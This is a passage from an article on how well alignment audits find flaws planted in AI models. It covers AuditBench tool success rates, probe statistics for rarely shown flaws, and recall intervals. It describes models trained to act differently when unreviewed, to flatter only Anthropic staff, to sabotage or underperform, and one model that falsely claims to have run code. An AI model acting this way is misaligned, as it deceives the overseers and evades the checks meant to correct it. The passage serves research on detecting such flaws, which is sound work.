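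The average success rate across all tools was 51% for the easiest group of AuditBench models and 22% for the hardest. The easiest group had learned their behaviour from documents describing it, and the hardest from conversations demonstrating it. Sheshadri and colleagues also used different methods to train the two groups not to confess.

**Access.** More access did not always help.

| What the AuditBench agent had besides ordinary chat | Success rate |
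|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| A tool that has the model continue many varied pieces of raw text | 58.0% |
| A tool that has the model write many users' messages | 53.2% |
| Summaries of conversations from another auditing agent | 30.9% |
| A tool that alters the model's activations to make it more honest | 22.3% |

The last tool requires access to the model's internals, yet it made the agent perform worse. Models altered by the tool often reported faults they didn't have, and the agent wasted effort on these false leads. Anthropic's earlier agent, by contrast, won its auditing game using interpretability tools and a search of the training data.

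A tool's value also depends on the kind of flaw and how it was planted. The tool that continues raw text succeeded in about 85% of runs on the document-trained models, which implies about 31% on the others. Conversation summaries raised the agent's success at detecting deference to users from 17 to 41 of 64 runs, but lowered its success at detecting the animal welfare flaw from 60 to 37. An average over 14 behaviours hides both effects, so a developer choosing tools should look at the results for each kind of flaw.

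None of these studies planted one flaw at a series of strengths, as a dilution series would. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, use a technique that could do this. ("Model organism" is the researchers' term for a model with a planted flaw.) They mix the parameters of the flawed model with those of the original:

mixed model = (1 − q) × original + q × flawed.

The flaw has its full strength at q = 1, and q = 0 gives the unaltered original model, which can serve as the blank. Wang and colleagues use the mixture to restore abilities that the training had damaged. A tester could instead make versions at several values of q, measure how often each shows the flaw, and have agents audit each one 20 times or more. This would give a detection limit in terms of how often the flaw appears, such as "the audit finds this flaw 95% of the time if it appears in at least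 2% of relevant conversations".

### Flaws that appear only on rare inputs

An auditor can't recognise a flaw that never appears during the audit. If each probe (a test conversation, for example) has probability p of making the model show its flaw, then n independent probes all miss it with probability (1 − p)^n, the same formula that underlies the rule of three. The table gives the chance that at least one probe shows the flaw when n is 50 (the number of standard prompts several AuditBench tools use), 700 (the number of instructions in the sabotage game) and 2,100 (the number of conversations in that game).

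| Probability per probe | 50 probes | 700 probes | 2,100 probes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 39% | 99.9% | almost 100% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 5% | 50% | 88% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.5% | 7% | 19% |

The sabotage audit falls between the last two columns, because conversations that start from the same instruction tend to go the same way. By the rule of three, a flaw with a 1 in 700 chance of appearing per probe had a 95% chance of appearing at least once in the audit if all the conversations were independent. If only the instructions were independent, the flaw would need a 1 in 230 chance per probe to reach the same 95%. The audit's recall for such flaws is at most 95%, since somebody still has to notice them.

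Good auditors do better than random probing because they choose probes likely to expose a flaw. One AuditBench model gives only positive feedback to researchers at Anthropic and behaves normally with everyone else. Ordinary prompts would almost never reveal this, and the auditing agent rarely found it by chatting with the model. When the agent had a tool that makes the model write users' messages, it found the flaw in 15 of 16 runs on one version of the model and 14 of 16 on another. The invented users often claimed to work at Anthropic, which gave the agent a clue about what to test. In an audit, p therefore depends on the auditor's probes as well as on the model, and it can be far higher or lower than the rate in ordinary use.

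Targeted testing can also miss a planted flaw. In *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026) trained five models to misbehave only when their instructions suggest that nobody will review the answers, and paired each with a control that lacked the flaw. They tried ten known prompting attacks on every model and collected 100 answers per attack. The flawed models revealed the behaviour no more often than the controls did.

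The researchers then trained each model on 450 blatant examples of its suspected behaviour, but allowed only a small share of its parameters to change. Under this restriction, a model that already has the behaviour should learn it more readily. With 5% of the parameters trainable, the flawed model showed the behaviour more strongly than its control in all five pairs. The auditor has to guess what the flaw is, but doesn't need to know what triggers it. The right share of parameters also varies. If too few can change, neither model learns anything, and if too many can, both learn the behaviour equally well.

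### Are planted flaws easier or harder to find than real ones?

A planted transcript mostly needs to look realistic, but a planted flaw must also resemble a real one inside the model. There are reasons to expect that tests on planted flaws will sometimes overestimate and sometimes underestimate how well an audit finds real flaws.

Planted flaws may be too easy to find because training on a narrow topic leaves traces. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) examines 33 models with planted behaviours and reports that comparing activations before and after training reveals the topic of the training. A flaw that arose gradually during a developer's main training might leave no such trace. Treutlein and colleagues add that some of their three saboteurs' incriminating statements may have been a side effect of the training method, although the auditor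 also found plain acts of sabotage by all three.

Planted flaws may also be too hard to detect. Taylor and colleagues trained their models directly to underperform, so the models didn't need to reason about it in writing. A model that decided to underperform through its own reasoning might reveal this in what it wrote. Training can also damage a model in ways that make the auditor's tools less effective. Wang and colleagues examined 80 published models with a hidden decision rule and found that their general chat quality had fallen to 86% of the original model's. When the researchers retrained the models by a gentler method, one interpretability tool improved most on the models that had regained the most ability. In a separate set of 19 models, the same tool worked better on those whose general knowledge was closer to the original's (correlation 0.76).

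A third objection is that a planted flaw may differ in kind from the flaw an audit is meant to find. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) argues that ordinary fine-tuning changes what a model does but not what it believes. A model trained to give false answers may therefore give them by reflex, without intending to deceive. A detector that catches this reflex could miss a model that deceives as part of a plan.

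Researchers have partly answered these objections. AuditBench varies the training method because nobody knows which method best imitates a real flaw. A tool that works on all four groups of models is a safer choice than one that works on only one. Wang and colleagues propose checking every flawed model for lost abilities and unnatural output before using it in a test. Neither remedy shows how closely planted flaws resemble real ones.

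Testing audits on flaws that nobody planted is more direct, and Kane and colleagues did this with two open models. Other researchers had found that Gemma3-27b-it expresses apparent distress after several turns of conversation, and that Qwen3.6-35B-A3B sometimes claims to have run code that it hasn't. With only 5% of the trainable parameters free to change, Qwen's score for false claims was 64% of its score with all of them free. For angry outbursts and recommending hard drugs, two behaviours that the earlier search had not found in Qwen, the figure was zero. Gemma's distress also stood out from other behaviours on this measure.

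This is good evidence that the method isn't merely detecting traces of artificial training. But people had already found both flaws by other means, so, like all reported cases, they are a sample biased towards what is easy to notice. Kane and colleagues also knew which behaviours to test for and did not compare their method with others in a realistic audit.

### What a handful of models can support

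Even if the planted flaws were perfectly realistic, most of these games would be too small to measure recall. The table gives exact 95% intervals for the results, treating each result as a series of independent trials.

| Game | Flaws found | Recall, 95% interval | Sound models accused | False alarm rate, 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marks and colleagues | 3 of 4 teams | 19–99% | no blanks | unknown |
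| Taylor and colleagues, practice | 1 of 2 | 1–99% | 0 of 3 | 0–71% |
| The same, final game, before training access | 1 of 2 | 1–99% | 3 of 3 | 29–100% |
| The same, with training access | 1 of 2 | 1–99% | 2 of 3 | 9–99% |
| Treutlein and colleagues | 3 of 3 | 29–100% | 0 of 2 | 0–84% |
| Anthropic's conversation agent | 7 of 10 | 35–93% | not reported | unknown |

Taylor and colleagues acknowledge that ten models and one team of auditors can't provide statistical guarantees. The first row is even weaker evidence than its interval suggests, because all four teams investigated the same model. The interval of 19% to 99% describes how often similar teams would solve that one game. It doesn't describe what share of hidden flaws they would find, since the teams were tested on only one model.

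AuditBench's 16 runs per model have the same limitation. If all 896 runs with each set of tools were independent, the 35.5% success rate for ordinary chat would have a standard error of 1.6 percentage points. But the runs cover only 14 behaviours. If the agent always found some of them and never found the others, the standard error for a new behaviour of the same general kind would be about 13 points. The actual standard error is between these two figures. Comparisons between tools are more reliable because every tool was tested on the same models.

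As with a classifier's blanks, showing an error rate below 5% with 95% confidence takes 59 cases without an error. A tester would need 59 different flawed models to check the audit's recall and another 59 sound ones to check its false alarm rate. Finding all 14 AuditBench behaviours would show, with the same confidence, only that recall is at least about 81%. Few developers are likely to test on that many models soon, because training a model with a new flaw costs much more than writing a transcript.

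The width of these intervals matters most when an audit finds nothing. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 10% chance that a new model has a hidden flaw, and that the audit never accuses a sound model. If the audit's recall is d, the chance of a flaw after a clean result is

0.1(1 − d) / (0.1(1 − d) + 0.9).

If an audit with a recall of 75% finds nothing, the chance that the model has the flaw falls from 10% to 2.7%. Three successes in four give an interval for recall of 19% to 99%. The chance falls only to 8.3% at the low end of that interval, and to 0.1% at the high end.
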